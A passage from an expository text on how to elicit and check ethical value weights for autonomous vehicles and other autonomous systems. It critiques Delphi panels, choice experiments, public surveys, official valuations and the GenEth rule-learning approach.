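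The policy panel of Dubljević and colleagues combined several of these methods. Veljko Dubljević drafted a list of harms and benefits from the literature on the ethics of autonomous vehicles and from agency reports. Six of the researchers, including Dubljević, discussed and revised it. All 19 panellists then tried it out in a Delphi survey and discussed it again at a one-day workshop at North Carolina State University in February 2020. The final list had 13 harms and eight benefits.

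Five surveys asked for weights, for ratings of the four policies' harms and benefits on a four-point scale, and for the same ratings again on a ten-point scale. A sixth survey after the workshop asked for weights that added up to 100.

In the open-ended survey of weights, panellists could use any scale they liked, so one might score items out of 1 and another out of 100. The researchers rescaled each person's weights to total 100. They report that all but a couple of panellists had a similar sense of what mattered. Their evidence is a graph of each person's running total from the first item to the last. Every line must end at 100, so the lines can look closer than the separate weights are.

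On both scales, the panel judged the present system the most harmful, followed by unregulated deployment, regulated private ownership and regulated commercial fleets. It also rated regulated fleets the most beneficial. With the weights and ratings combined, regulated fleets scored slightly higher than regulated private ownership and much higher than unregulated deployment.

Several features of the study make this ranking less secure than it looks:

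- **The panel studied itself.** All 15 authors sat on the panel, together with four people whom the paper thanks in its acknowledgements. The person who drafted the list also rated the policies. Co-authors of a paper have a reason to reach a shared conclusion.
- **The second ratings were not independent.** Panellists saw the results of the four-point survey before they filled in the ten-point one. The similar ranking on the second scale is therefore weak confirmation of the first.
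- **Some benefits favour regulation by definition.** Two of the eight are oversight and the recognition of government's proper role. A policy with no regulation can hardly score well on either, and oversight was one of the two largest benefits that the panel found.
- **The present system had no benefits.** The researchers treated it as the baseline and didn't ask about its benefits, so its place in the combined comparison reflects harms alone.
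- **Some effects may count twice.** Time lost in traffic jams is an example of a harm, and reducing traffic jams is an example of a benefit.

The documents also contain two slips. In the preprint, Dubljevic and colleagues list four political scientists, seven transport engineers, five philosophers, three computer scientists and one specialist in organisational behaviour, which adds up to 20 people instead of 19. Perhaps somebody counted in two fields. Both versions also give the highest possible total for 13 harms as 52 (13 × 4), but the scale runs from 0 to 3, so the highest total is 39. The mistake doesn't change the order of the policies, but it can mislead a reader about their severity, because a total of 26 is two thirds of the real maximum rather than half.

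The researchers suggest in their preprint that the shared feedback may have affected the later answers, citing a rise in Cronbach's alpha from 0.863 to 0.916 for harms and from 0.901 to 0.941 for benefits. Alpha measures whether the items in a questionnaire rise and fall together, not whether the panellists agree, and a finer scale could raise it without any feedback. A better check would compare each person's answers before and after the feedback. The researchers published their raw data, so others can test the ranking.

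The panel's ratings varied most for damage to the natural environment, which the researchers attributed to different ideas about the technology and how people will use it. The panelists disagree about facts here, so averaging their ratings doesn't resolve the disagreement, though evidence on emissions and mileage might.

### Does agreement show learning or conformity?

When a panel's answers converge after feedback, its members may have learned from one another or just followed the group. Experts can reasonably change their answers even without hearing new arguments, because disagreement from an equally knowledgeable colleague is some evidence that they are wrong. *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process* finds that Delphi studies fit moderate versions of this view better than the rule that experts should stand firm.

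*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives experimental evidence for learning. Dalkey asked groups of 11 to 30 university students factual questions, such as how many votes Kennedy won in Texas in 1960, and showed them the group's median and quartiles before they answered again. Across 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. This helps explain the gain, because the less accurate students brought the median closer to the true answer when they moved towards the group.

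The same experiments also found evidence of conformity. How far students moved their answers depended much more on how far they were from the median than from the truth. The spread of answers also shrank more than the errors did, so the second round looked more reliable than it was. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* likewise found substantial social influence in an experiment where members saw only a summary of the group's answers. *Delphi Critique* makes the harshest charge, that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

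Whether feedback helps depends partly on whether it gives members the group's average or reasons they can check. In two small tests, Dalkey found no improvement when students answered again without feedback. But in later studies that Rowe and Wright review, people who merely answered again did as well as or better than those who saw the group's average. In Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment, people who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

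None of this directly settles the question for weights, which are value judgments. Dalkey proposed three tests for value judgments: individual answers should not be scattered at random, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. The second test can't distinguish learning from conformity, since both produce convergence. Dalkey also noted some evidence that personal value judgments converge very little. If a panel's weights for legality converged quickly, its members may therefore have been unsure of the facts or of what the question meant.

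Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, studied judgments closer to the choice of attributes. In five Delphi studies, 628 mental health professionals judged which aspects of functioning were relevant to treating schizophrenia, then judged them again after seeing what percentage of colleagues had called each one relevant. Only 11% of the judgments changed. The percentage calling an aspect relevant usually rose if it had been at least 75%, and usually fell if it had been lower.

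The researchers describe a fall below 75% as a loss of consensus, but a fall from 40% to 30% is also a move towards the majority. Between 50% and 75%, members tended to move against the majority, perhaps because the instructions asked for as short a list as practical and they dropped doubtful items. Everybody received the feedback, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds without it.

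Randomised trials offer better evidence. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) describes trials in which patients and health professionals rated the importance of possible results of surgery, or of information about it, from 1 to 9. Before the second round, half saw only their own group's scores and half saw both groups' scores separately. The kind of feedback made little difference to how often people changed their ratings, but between 3% and 22% of the items passed the cut-off for the final list under only one kind of feedback.

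Chance could explain some of those differences, since an item close to the cut-off needs only a few votes to cross it. But in all three trials, patients and professionals agreed on more items when they had seen each other's scores. The organisers' choice of feedback can therefore change which considerations are kept, even when nobody argues for or against them. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to this kind of research, warns that showing a single pooled score hides any differences between groups.

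The safest course for a vehicle panel is to show members each other's reasons before the averages, keep each discipline's answers separate, and ask anyone who changes a weight to explain why. An explanation such as "I hadn't thought about the car following behind the cyclist" shows that the member has learned something. If a member gives no reason, they may only have moved closer to the median, and the organisers should give more credence to their original answer.

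### Two camps behind one average

Averaging answers can hide information, as a survey of European transport researchers shows. Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, questioned members of WISE-ACT, a research network on the wider effects of automated driving, in December 2018, December 2019 and May 2021. They received 61, 26 and 15 complete replies. The third wave was too small to analyse, and only 19 people had answered both of the first two.

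Respondents rated how driverless vehicles would change 38 things, such as congestion, emissions and obesity, from "decrease greatly" (1) to "increase greatly" (5). These ratings are forecasts of effects, not weights for a value function. The answers of the 19 people who responded twice were mostly stable, though many became slightly less optimistic. The second time, they expected all new cars to be fully automated by 2070 instead of 2060. Only three of the 38 average ratings changed significantly, and about four would be expected to do so by chance at the loosest threshold the researchers used.

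Respondents disagreed more than the average suggests. For the total energy that vehicles will use, the first-wave average was 2.9, or almost no change, but only 20% of respondents expected no change, while 46% expected a fall and 35% a rise. Kroesen and colleagues grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers and found 46 optimists and 15 sceptics. The sceptics thought that people would travel more once they could do other things in the car, which would increase congestion and emissions. Both groups expected fewer road deaths.

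A year later, 16 of the 19 were still in the same camp. Two had become sceptics and one had become an optimist. The method puts everyone into one camp or the other, so it may exaggerate the division, but the division doesn't seem to be temporary.

Dropouts can also make a group's opinion appear to change. Eight of the 15 sceptics answered the second survey, compared with 11 of the 46 optimists, and this alone raised the sceptics' share of respondents from 25% to 42%. Kroesen and colleagues avoided this error by comparing only the 19 people who answered both surveys, and organisers of a Delphi study should do the same between rounds.

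The camps in WISE-ACT disagree mainly about facts, so traffic data may eventually resolve their disagreement. When camps disagree about values, the organisers can build a separate value function for each and run them all on the same situations. In the earlier example, the engineers give legality a weight of 0.30 and the ethicists give it 0.10, while both give 0.18 to a delay of up to 60 seconds. If each second of delay has equal weight and the two manoeuvres are equally comfortable, a vehicle using the ethicists' function crosses the line to avoid any delay longer than 33 seconds. A vehicle using the engineers' function always waits, because even a full minute's delay has less weight than breaking the law.

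In the simulated encounter, the delay is 17 seconds and both functions stay behind the cyclist, so nobody has to settle the disagreement. The functions differ only for delays between 33 and 60 seconds. Averaging over the whole panel of three engineers and nine ethicists would set the limit at 50 seconds, which neither camp chose. If a legislature sees both functions, it can decide whether a car that would lose between 33 and 60 seconds behind a cyclist may cross the line when the opposite lane is empty, which is a narrower question than how much legality matters.

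## Checking the weights against other evidence

Nobody can look up the right weight for legality, so organisers have to test a panel's weights indirectly. They can start with evidence from the panel itself, such as the same specialists' answers on another day, and then move on to evidence that is independent of the panel.

| Check | What the organisers compare | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
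| Repeat questions | One person's answers on two occasions | The person has no settled view, or read the question differently |
| Another method | Swing weights and weights inferred from choices | One method steers the answers or hides the range |
| Other people | The panel and the public | The groups hold different values, or pictured different situations |
| Official valuations | The prices of time and risk that the weights imply | Somebody misjudged a range or a small probability |
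| Observed driving | The panel's weights and weights that fit real drivers | Drivers misjudge risks or break rules, or the panel missed something they notice |
| Simulated behaviour | The vehicle's manoeuvres and people's opinions of them | The formula, a scale or the list of attributes is wrong |

### Asking the same question again

The organiser repeats the weighting questions after two or three weeks, when the specialists have probably forgotten their numbers. If a person's answers vary randomly around a stable opinion, the variance is half the average squared difference between their first and second answers.

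Suppose five specialists first give legality 40, 20, 30, 10 and 25 points, and later give it 30, 25, 30, 20 and 20. The squared differences average 50. Half of that, 25, is the variance of a single answer, so its standard deviation is 5 points. In the swing-weighting example, the car waits behind the cyclist if legality is worth more than 25 points. An answer of 30 is only one standard deviation above that, so the organiser should go back to the specialist before relying on it. If everybody's second answer moves in the same direction, something that happened in between, such as a crash in the news, probably caused the change.

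### Inferring weights from choices

Consistent answers can still be wrong if the method misleads people, so the next check uses a different method, the discrete choice experiment. Respondents choose between described options, and the analyst infers the weights from their choices without asking them to put a number on importance.

The best-known survey of this kind for vehicles is the Moral Machine, the website whose data fed the voting system described earlier. Visitors decided whether a vehicle should swerve or continue, and the possible victims differed in age, sex, fitness and social status. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences worldwide were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young. Gros and colleagues object that the answers don't show why respondents favoured children, who might seem more vulnerable or have more of their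 lives ahead of them. Respondents also could not add considerations of their own. The website is little help with the cyclist example because its dilemmas are about who dies, not delay or comfort.

Analysts usually fit a multinomial logit model to choices. It assumes that people add up the weighted attributes of each option, as in the additive formula, but that a random amount also enters each total, for inattention, mood and whatever the description leaves out. If V is an option's total without the random part, the chance that somebody chooses option A is

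P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + …]

with one term in the brackets for every option. (This form follows if the random amounts are independent and have what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.) With two options, only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 0 gives each a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the better option 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

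The analyst infers the weights from the percentage of respondents who choose each option. Suppose respondents choose between waiting behind the cyclist and passing wide across the solid line, and find the two equally comfortable. When waiting adds a 60-second delay, 60% choose to wait, so waiting is ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41. When it adds 30 seconds, 80% wait, and the lead is ln(80/20), or 1.39. Thirty seconds of delay therefore count for 0.98, and a minute for 1.96 if every second counts equally. Since waiting is still ahead by 0.41 after a minute's delay, legality is worth 0.41 + 1.96 = 2.37, or about 72 seconds of delay. With more attributes, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable.

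The organiser can compare the 72 seconds with the panel's answers. In the swing-weighting example, for instance, the first specialist valued legality at two minutes. The organiser can't compare the raw coefficients this way, because careless answers push every percentage towards 50% and shrink all the coefficients. A coefficient of 2 in one survey can therefore reflect a weaker preference than a coefficient of 1 in another.

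### An experiment with 24 choices each

In a study published in December 2025, Gros and colleagues used this method to estimate an ethical goal function. They recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands. Most were students, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. After attention checks, 87 remained.

Each participant completed 24 tasks from a set of 30. Each task showed two actions in a table with six rows: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age (labeled "fair innings"), the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental harm. Each row had up to four levels. Participants chose one of the actions or neither.

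In a pilot, physical harm had dominated people's decisions. To find out what else mattered, Gros and colleagues kept the harm levels within each task close together. The 18 non-critical tasks involved no injury or a minor one, and the 12 critical tasks involved severe injury or death. They fitted a logit model to each kind of task and joined the two with a strict rule that the vehicle always prefers a non-critical action to a critical one. The vehicle uses the logit weights only to choose between actions of the same kind. No task offered a choice between a non-critical action and a critical one, so the main experiment could not test the rule.

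The reported fit is 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one. The measure is McFadden's rho-squared,

ρ² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(baseline)

where L is the probability that a model gives to all the observed answers together. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The baseline here treats the two actions and "neither" as equally likely. But participants chose "neither" in only 72 of 2,088 answers, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from knowing that people rarely opt out.

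If the baseline is a coin toss between the two actions, the same likelihoods give a fit of only 0.10 and 0.14. That baseline would be right if nobody had opted out. A fairer one gives "neither" its actual share of 3.4% and divides the rest evenly between the two actions. The fit is then about 0.24 and 0.28, assuming that people opted out equally often in both kinds of task. The models learned something about the participants, but much less than the published figures imply.

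Prediction is easier to interpret. Gros and colleagues divided the answers into five parts, fitted a simplified model to four of them, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this for each part. The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy in the separate parts ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%. The parts are almost exactly equal in size, which suggests that the researchers divided the answers without keeping those for the same task together. If so, the model had been fitted to other people's answers to the tasks it was tested on, and the 63.8% doesn't show how well it would do in a new traffic situation.

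Disagreement among the participants also limits how accurate a single model for all of them can be. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement as Cohen's kappa does but for larger groups, was 0.29, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. A single function for everybody can do no better than pick the more popular action in each task. If participants chose the first and second actions about equally often overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that picking the more popular action would be right no more than about 77% of the time. On that assumption, at least 23 of the model's 36 percentage points of error were unavoidable with any single set of weights.

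The evidence that individuals answered consistently is weak. The questionnaire repeated at least one task, but Gros and colleagues report no result for it. As evidence, they instead cite that participants switched between the first and second option from one task to the next 56% of the time. Someone choosing at random would switch 50% of the time. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

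### Why ratings and choices disagree

The group's earlier study, in which 100 people rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5, provides a comparison. The costs below are differences between coefficients in the critical model:

| Attribute | Rating in critical scenarios | Cost in the choice model | What the cost refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 1.15 | Severe injury to death |
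| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 0.55 | Moderate distress to severe trauma |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 1.89 | A victim who caused the danger to one who did not |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 1.77 | A victim over 80 to one aged 20 to 49 |
| Legality | 2.42 | 1.87 | A lawful action to a severe violation |

Legality ranked sixth of ten in the ratings, but in the choice model a severe violation, such as running a red light, carries more weight than the difference between severe injury and death. Taken literally, the model predicts that 67% of people would rather the vehicle killed somebody lawfully than severely injured somebody by running a red light. It predicts that 64% would prefer the lawful death even if the offence were only briefly entering a bus lane. This is hard to believe, because all the participants said that a vehicle should always consider physical harm, and only 13% said the same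 of legality.

The restricted harm levels explain part of the gap. In critical tasks, somebody always suffered at least a severe injury and moderate distress, so the model measures only the last step on each of those scales. Those two steps have the lowest costs in the table. Legality kept its full range, from lawful to severe violation. People who rated physical harm were probably thinking of the full range from no injury to death.

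Comparing coefficients with different baselines can make the gap look even larger. The published coefficient is −0.70 for death and +0.45 for severe injury, a difference of 1.15. Lawful action has a coefficient of zero, so the −1.87 for running a red light is already the full difference. A reader who compares −1.87 directly with −0.70 would conclude that running a red light matters over two and a half times as much as a death. In the non-critical model, where the baselines are different again, the penalty is 1.01 for a severe violation and 1.12 for a minor injury.

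Differences between the samples are a less likely cause. Both studies questioned mostly young people at universities, and the participants in the choice experiment also played down legality when asked about it directly, even though their choices gave it weight. They seldom mentioned it when explaining those choices, and 21% said that a vehicle should never consider it.

Choosing from a table may itself inflate the weight of minor considerations. Legality and death each take up one of the six rows, and someone who finds a task difficult may simply count the rows on which each action does better. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that choice models can capture shortcuts like this instead of real preferences.

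The critical tasks also provide too little information. The 12 tasks yield 12 comparisons between two actions, but the full model has 15 parameters, 14 for the steps between levels and one for any tendency to prefer the option shown first. The comparisons alone cannot determine all 15, so the estimates have to rely on the few people who answered "neither". This may be why a minor infraction has a larger penalty than a moderate one (1.71 against 1.24), and why 13 pairs of coefficients had correlations above 0.8. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some coefficients before testing predictions, and they have published the data, so others can try simpler models.

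Neither the rating nor the coefficient can be used as a weight for legality. A better experiment would have more tasks and describe harm as a probability, so that participants could weigh a small risk of injury against an infraction. It would also include delay, which is needed to infer from the choices how long a car should wait before crossing a line.

### Asking the public about rules

In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) asked the British public how a self-driving bus should behave. More than 2,000 people took part in an online survey, mostly through Facebook, and the researchers analysed 1,502 of the responses. They also held two workshops in London with 15 people in all.

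Survey respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10. They gave an average of 7.68 to the statement that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for instance by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 miles an hour. They gave an average of 7.32 to the statement that it should break the rules to avoid a collision, for instance by swerving across double white lines when a pedestrian steps into the road. These answers fit a value function that gives the most weight to injury, less to legality and the least to delay.

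The workshop members seemed stricter about the law than the survey respondents. Several insisted that the bus must always obey the rules, and most of those who discussed an ambulance stuck behind the bus did not want the bus to go through a red light to make way. When the members ranked eight considerations, legality came third, close behind the safety of other road users and trust, whereas it came near the bottom in the survey.

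Much of this difference comes from how Reed and colleagues scored the survey. They scored each consideration from −10 to 10, counting agreement with some statements for it and agreement with others against it. If the cyclist statement counts for legality and the pedestrian statement counts against it, the two averages give legality a score of (7.68 − 7.32) / 2 = 0.18. Respondents then look indifferent to the law, although they had a clear view of when other considerations should outweigh it.

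The workshop members ranked the general principle that vehicles must obey the rules "at all times". They had discussed breaking rules to save time or help an ambulance, but not to prevent a collision with a pedestrian. One member who said that the bus should not break the law immediately gave an exception, a traffic light stuck on red. To find out whether the two groups disagree, the researchers would have to ask both about the same cases.

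The survey may conflict more seriously with the specialists. Only one of the 18 specialists interviewed said that the car should stay behind the cyclist, whereas most survey respondents opposed crossing the lines. But the specialists saw a video in which the opposite lane was empty. The survey respondents read a statement that didn't describe the lane, and those who pictured oncoming traffic would have been answering a question about safety.

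On some other statements, the public was too divided for a panel to match its views. When asked whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, respondents averaged 5.23, with a quarter at the midpoint and the rest spread across the scale. For many such questions, Reed and colleagues doubt that people could agree on a mathematical description of how vehicles should behave.

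### The prices that weights imply

Organisers can compare their weights with the prices governments put on risk and time when deciding which roads to improve. The value of a statistical life is what an agency is willing to spend to prevent one expected death, for example by removing a one-in-a-million risk for each of a million people. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025 and $13.7 million for 2024. California's transport department, Caltrans, lists the federal value of an hour of personal travel as $21.80 in 2024 dollars.

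Suppose a panel's weights treat a delay of 60 seconds as being as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody. In 2024 dollars, the two sides of this trade are worth

- risk: 0.000001 × $13,700,000 = $13.70
- delay: (60 / 3,600) × $21.80 = $0.36

Compared with official values, the weights overvalue time relative to life by a factor of about 38, or 39 with the 2025 figure for a life. They imply that an hour is worth $822 if the official value of a life is right, or that a life is worth about $363,000 if the official value of time is right. At official values, one person should accept a 38-minute delay to avoid that risk.

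An organiser should first ask whose delay the specialists had in mind. If they pictured a bus carrying 38 people who each lose a minute, their weights agree with the official values. If they pictured one driver, they probably misjudged the risk, since few people can intuitively distinguish one in a million from one in 40 million.

The same check works on the swing weights for the cyclist. The first specialist gave 100 points to widening the gap from 0.5 to 2.0 metres and 20 points to saving a minute, so the wider gap is worth five minutes, or $1.82. That is the official price of a one-in-7.5-million risk of death. If crash researchers found that the narrow pass adds a one-in-a-million risk, the wider gap would need about 750 points, and more to cover injuries and fright.

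Official values also depend on judgment. The US Department of Transportation derives the value of travel time from people's incomes, and doubles it for time spent waiting for public transport. Its value of a statistical life has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes have grown, and it revised its guidance on costs and benefits again in December 2025 (US Department of Transportation, 2026). A panel may also have good reason to depart from the official price of risk. The cyclist has not agreed to the danger and gains nothing from the time the driver saves, but that supports giving time even less weight relative to risk. A mismatch by a factor of two or three is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, but a factor of nearly forty almost certainly means that somebody misunderstood a range or a probability.

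### Weights inferred from driving

Analysts can also fit a value function to recordings of human drivers, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They list the paths a driver could have taken and adjust the weights until the paths that drivers actually took score highest. A common version uses the logit formula, with paths in place of survey options. The evidence comes from real roads, where drivers lose time to delays and a mistake can hurt somebody.

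But the weights reflect the drivers' mistakes as well as their values. Suppose drivers will accept a 60-second delay to avoid what they believe is a one-in-a-million risk of killing a cyclist, and the true risk is ten in a million. An analyst who uses the true figure will conclude that they care about the cyclist's life only a tenth as much as they actually do. To avoid this error, the analyst needs to know what the drivers believe, which recordings don't show.

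The weights also reflect the position of the driver, who saves time by squeezing past a cyclist but doesn't feel the cyclist's fear. The weight for legality will be low on roads where the police seldom stop anyone, so it partly measures the chance of a fine. Because crashes are rare, recordings contain little evidence about how people weigh one serious harm against another.

Choosing better drivers to learn from still requires a value judgment. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* gives the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians. Similarly, an analyst who keeps only the recordings of careful drivers must first decide what counts as careful driving.

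Reed and colleagues raise three difficulties with learning to drive from examples. No set of examples can cover every dangerous situation, the system does not learn the reasons behind good behaviour and so can't apply them to new cases, and after a crash it cannot explain what it did. A function with a few named weights largely avoids the third difficulty, because an investigator can read the weights and recalculate the decision, but the first two remain.

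How much a mismatch matters depends on its direction. If drivers cross solid lines to save ten seconds and a vehicle using the panel's function would wait a minute, the drivers may just be impatient, and the panel has no reason to lower the weight on legality. If drivers regularly leave cyclists more room than the vehicle would, they may be responding to something the panel forgot, such as riders wobbling in the wind.

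### Watching what the vehicle does

A simulation tests the whole value function at once. The organisers run the function through many encounters, find the ones where a small change in the weights changes the manoeuvre, and show those encounters to the panel and to other people.

If specialists reject a manoeuvre that follows from their own weights, the fault may be in another part of the value function. In the cyclist model, for example, the scale for delay ends at 60 seconds, so the penalty stops increasing after that. In a simulation, a car that already expects to lose a minute might therefore follow a cyclist for ten minutes. Most people would notice this fault at once on a screen, but nobody is likely to spot it in a table of weights. The remedy is to extend the scale and increase the weight of delay to match.

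Gros and colleagues plan to show participants the decisions that their goal function produces and the considerations behind each one. Reed and colleagues suggest simulations that adjust to viewers' responses. If one person accepts the gap the vehicle leaves, the next person sees a smaller one, and if that person objects, the gap widens again. If the steps are equal, the gap settles around the size that half of the viewers accept. A regulator who wants 90% of viewers to accept the gap can widen it by nine centimetres after every objection and narrow it by one centimetre after every acceptance. These changes balance when nine viewers accept the gap for every one who objects.

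Simulations can also influence opinions, as the comparison of drawings and animations suggested. Giving some participants a written description of the same manoeuvre would show how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

### Does agreement make the weights right?

A set of weights could pass all these checks and still be morally wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that many attempts to align machines with human values commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what people ought to do from facts alone. For example, dishonesty is not ethical just because few people are honest. Similarly, a survey showing that most people prefer to wait behind the cyclist does not establish that waiting is right.

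The paper applies this objection to the Moral Machine. If a society places less value on the lives of a minority, a vehicle that copies that society's preferences will also give those lives less weight. The website's scenarios did not mention race or ethnicity, which avoided the problem, but leaving them out was an ethical decision that no data on preferences could justify.

The same problem applies to specialists. The paper also discusses a program that learned from the judgments of professional ethicists, and objects that ethicists often disagree and have intuitions much like other people's. If an organiser defends a weight by saying that the whole panel agreed on it, that agreement is still a fact about what some people think.

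One reply is that the weights get their authority from the procedure that set them. Reed and others argued in 2021 that ethical goal functions need democratic legitimacy, so that people who dislike how vehicles behave can say so when they vote. This argument avoids the fallacy by adding the moral premise that an accountable public body may settle such questions. That premise is narrower than the claim that machines ought to reflect human preferences, which *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* rejects because people regularly behave badly. It justifies letting a legislature set the weights, but doesn't guarantee that the legislature will set them correctly.

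Other scholars want to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgment, according to *Goodness behind a wheel*. If experts contribute only their own preferences, the combination is open to the same objection as either source alone. The organisers should therefore record the panel's arguments along with its numbers, so that other people can examine them and reject the bad ones.

A more practical reply is to let moral principles overrule the estimates. In the choice experiment, harm to somebody aged 20 to 49 had a weight 1.77 higher than harm to somebody over 80. That estimate is uncertain, but even an exact one should not be used in a vehicle if, as the German ethics code holds, nobody may choose between victims by age. Participants often called the use of age ethically problematic but used it anyway. An analyst who accepts the German principle should still include age when estimating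 the other weights, because they would otherwise pick up part of its effect. The analyst should then set the weight for age to zero in the vehicle's value function.

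## Care robots, in-car assistants and underwater vehicles

A car passing a cyclist puts a stranger at risk, and serious injuries are too rare to show quickly whether the car's value function is right. Other autonomous systems differ on both points, so specialists can help in different ways. Researchers have asked ethicists which actions a machine should prefer, interface designers how much an in-car assistant should do without being asked, and operators of underwater vehicles how likely a fault is to lead to the loss of the vehicle.

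### A rule learned from ethicists' judgments

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a program that derives a rule of preference from an ethicist's judgments of particular cases, so nobody has to specify weights. The ethicist first identifies the morally relevant features of a dilemma, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. Each feature brings a duty to minimise or maximise it, and a whole number represents how far an action fulfils or violates that duty. The ethicist then says which of two actions is better in each case, and the program searches for a rule that fits every answer.

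In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied this approach to a simulated and a real robot that cares for old people. The robot sorts its possible actions by the learned rule and carries out the top one (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*). But the dilemma that Anderson and Anderson work through step by step is whether a car should take control when its driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

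In the first case, an object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Leaving the driver alone and taking control score the same for preventing a collision and for staying in lane. For the driver's autonomy, leaving the driver alone scores 1 and taking control scores −1. The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone.

The program starts with a rule that treats all actions as equally good, and tightens it just enough to exclude the wrong answer. After this case, the rule prefers an action if

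Δautonomy ≥ −1

where Δ is the action's score minus the other action's score.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist prefers taking control, which is 2 points better on staying in lane and 2 points worse on autonomy. The first rule would reject that, so the program adds an alternative:

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The third case adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. Three more cases complete the set. The numbers below are the better action's lead over the other:

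| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by using a clear lane | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to a hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
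| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The final rule prefers an action that meets any one of five conditions:

1. It is better on staying in lane.
2. It is better on preventing a collision.
3. It is better on preventing imminent harm.
4. It is better on the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse on harm.
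5. It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

The procedure can also reveal a missing feature. If an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or score the existing ones more finely. An investigator can later trace each condition back to the cases it was derived from.

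The rule fails on the cyclist, though. The first condition ranks the narrow pass higher because it does better on staying in lane, but the third ranks the wide pass higher because it does better on preventing harm. Software that sorts actions by this rule would have to treat the two as equal or rank them by their order in its list. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and somebody's safety, so the program had no evidence about which matters more. One more case would correct this, and Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule.

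They chose logical conditions over a weighted sum because they had earlier proved that linear weights cannot capture how some duties interact. But a weighted sum does fit these six cases. With weights of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for every other feature, the better action always scores higher. Many other weights would also fit, so six judgments are far too few to determine how much each duty counts.

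### Twenty-eight questions for five ethicists

To test the rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists the same 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered assisted driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to press a patient who has refused treatment. The paper reports 28 questions for each of these four subjects, but its total of 140 answers from five people implies 28 questions altogether. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

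Seventeen of the 28 questions were cases the program had learned from. It accepts only rules that reproduce the original judgments on those cases, so its answers were certain to match them. Agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists share the judgments, but not that the program can handle a new case.

One of the five was also the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Given only this overall rate, the four outsiders' agreement with the system on the 11 new questions could be anywhere from 61%, if all 17 disagreements concerned those questions, to 100%, if none did.

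The two new driving questions were also close to the old ones. One repeated the hay bale case without the vehicle behind. In the other, the driver was slightly over the speed limit. If an analyst scores slight speeding as −1 and correcting it as 1, the rule has the car take control from the driver. All the needless speeding in the training cases was extreme, so the program had no example mild enough that the car should leave the driver alone. The test would be stronger if outside ethicists wrote the new questions and someone who had not seen the rule turned them into numbers.

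The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and they consider treatment refusal less suitable for an autonomous system. This limit is sensible, but a care robot that reminds patients to take medication will still meet patients who refuse it.

### How much a car's assistant should do unasked

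A car's assistant can suggest a song or change it without asking. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, tried to predict how much freedom people want to give it from the characteristics of each function. They began with a two-hour online workshop of six experts, three from universities and three from industry. The participants brainstormed, grouped their ideas and voted, and three of the researchers then settled the final lists. They arrived at five levels of autonomy:

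- Level 0: the user does the task alone.
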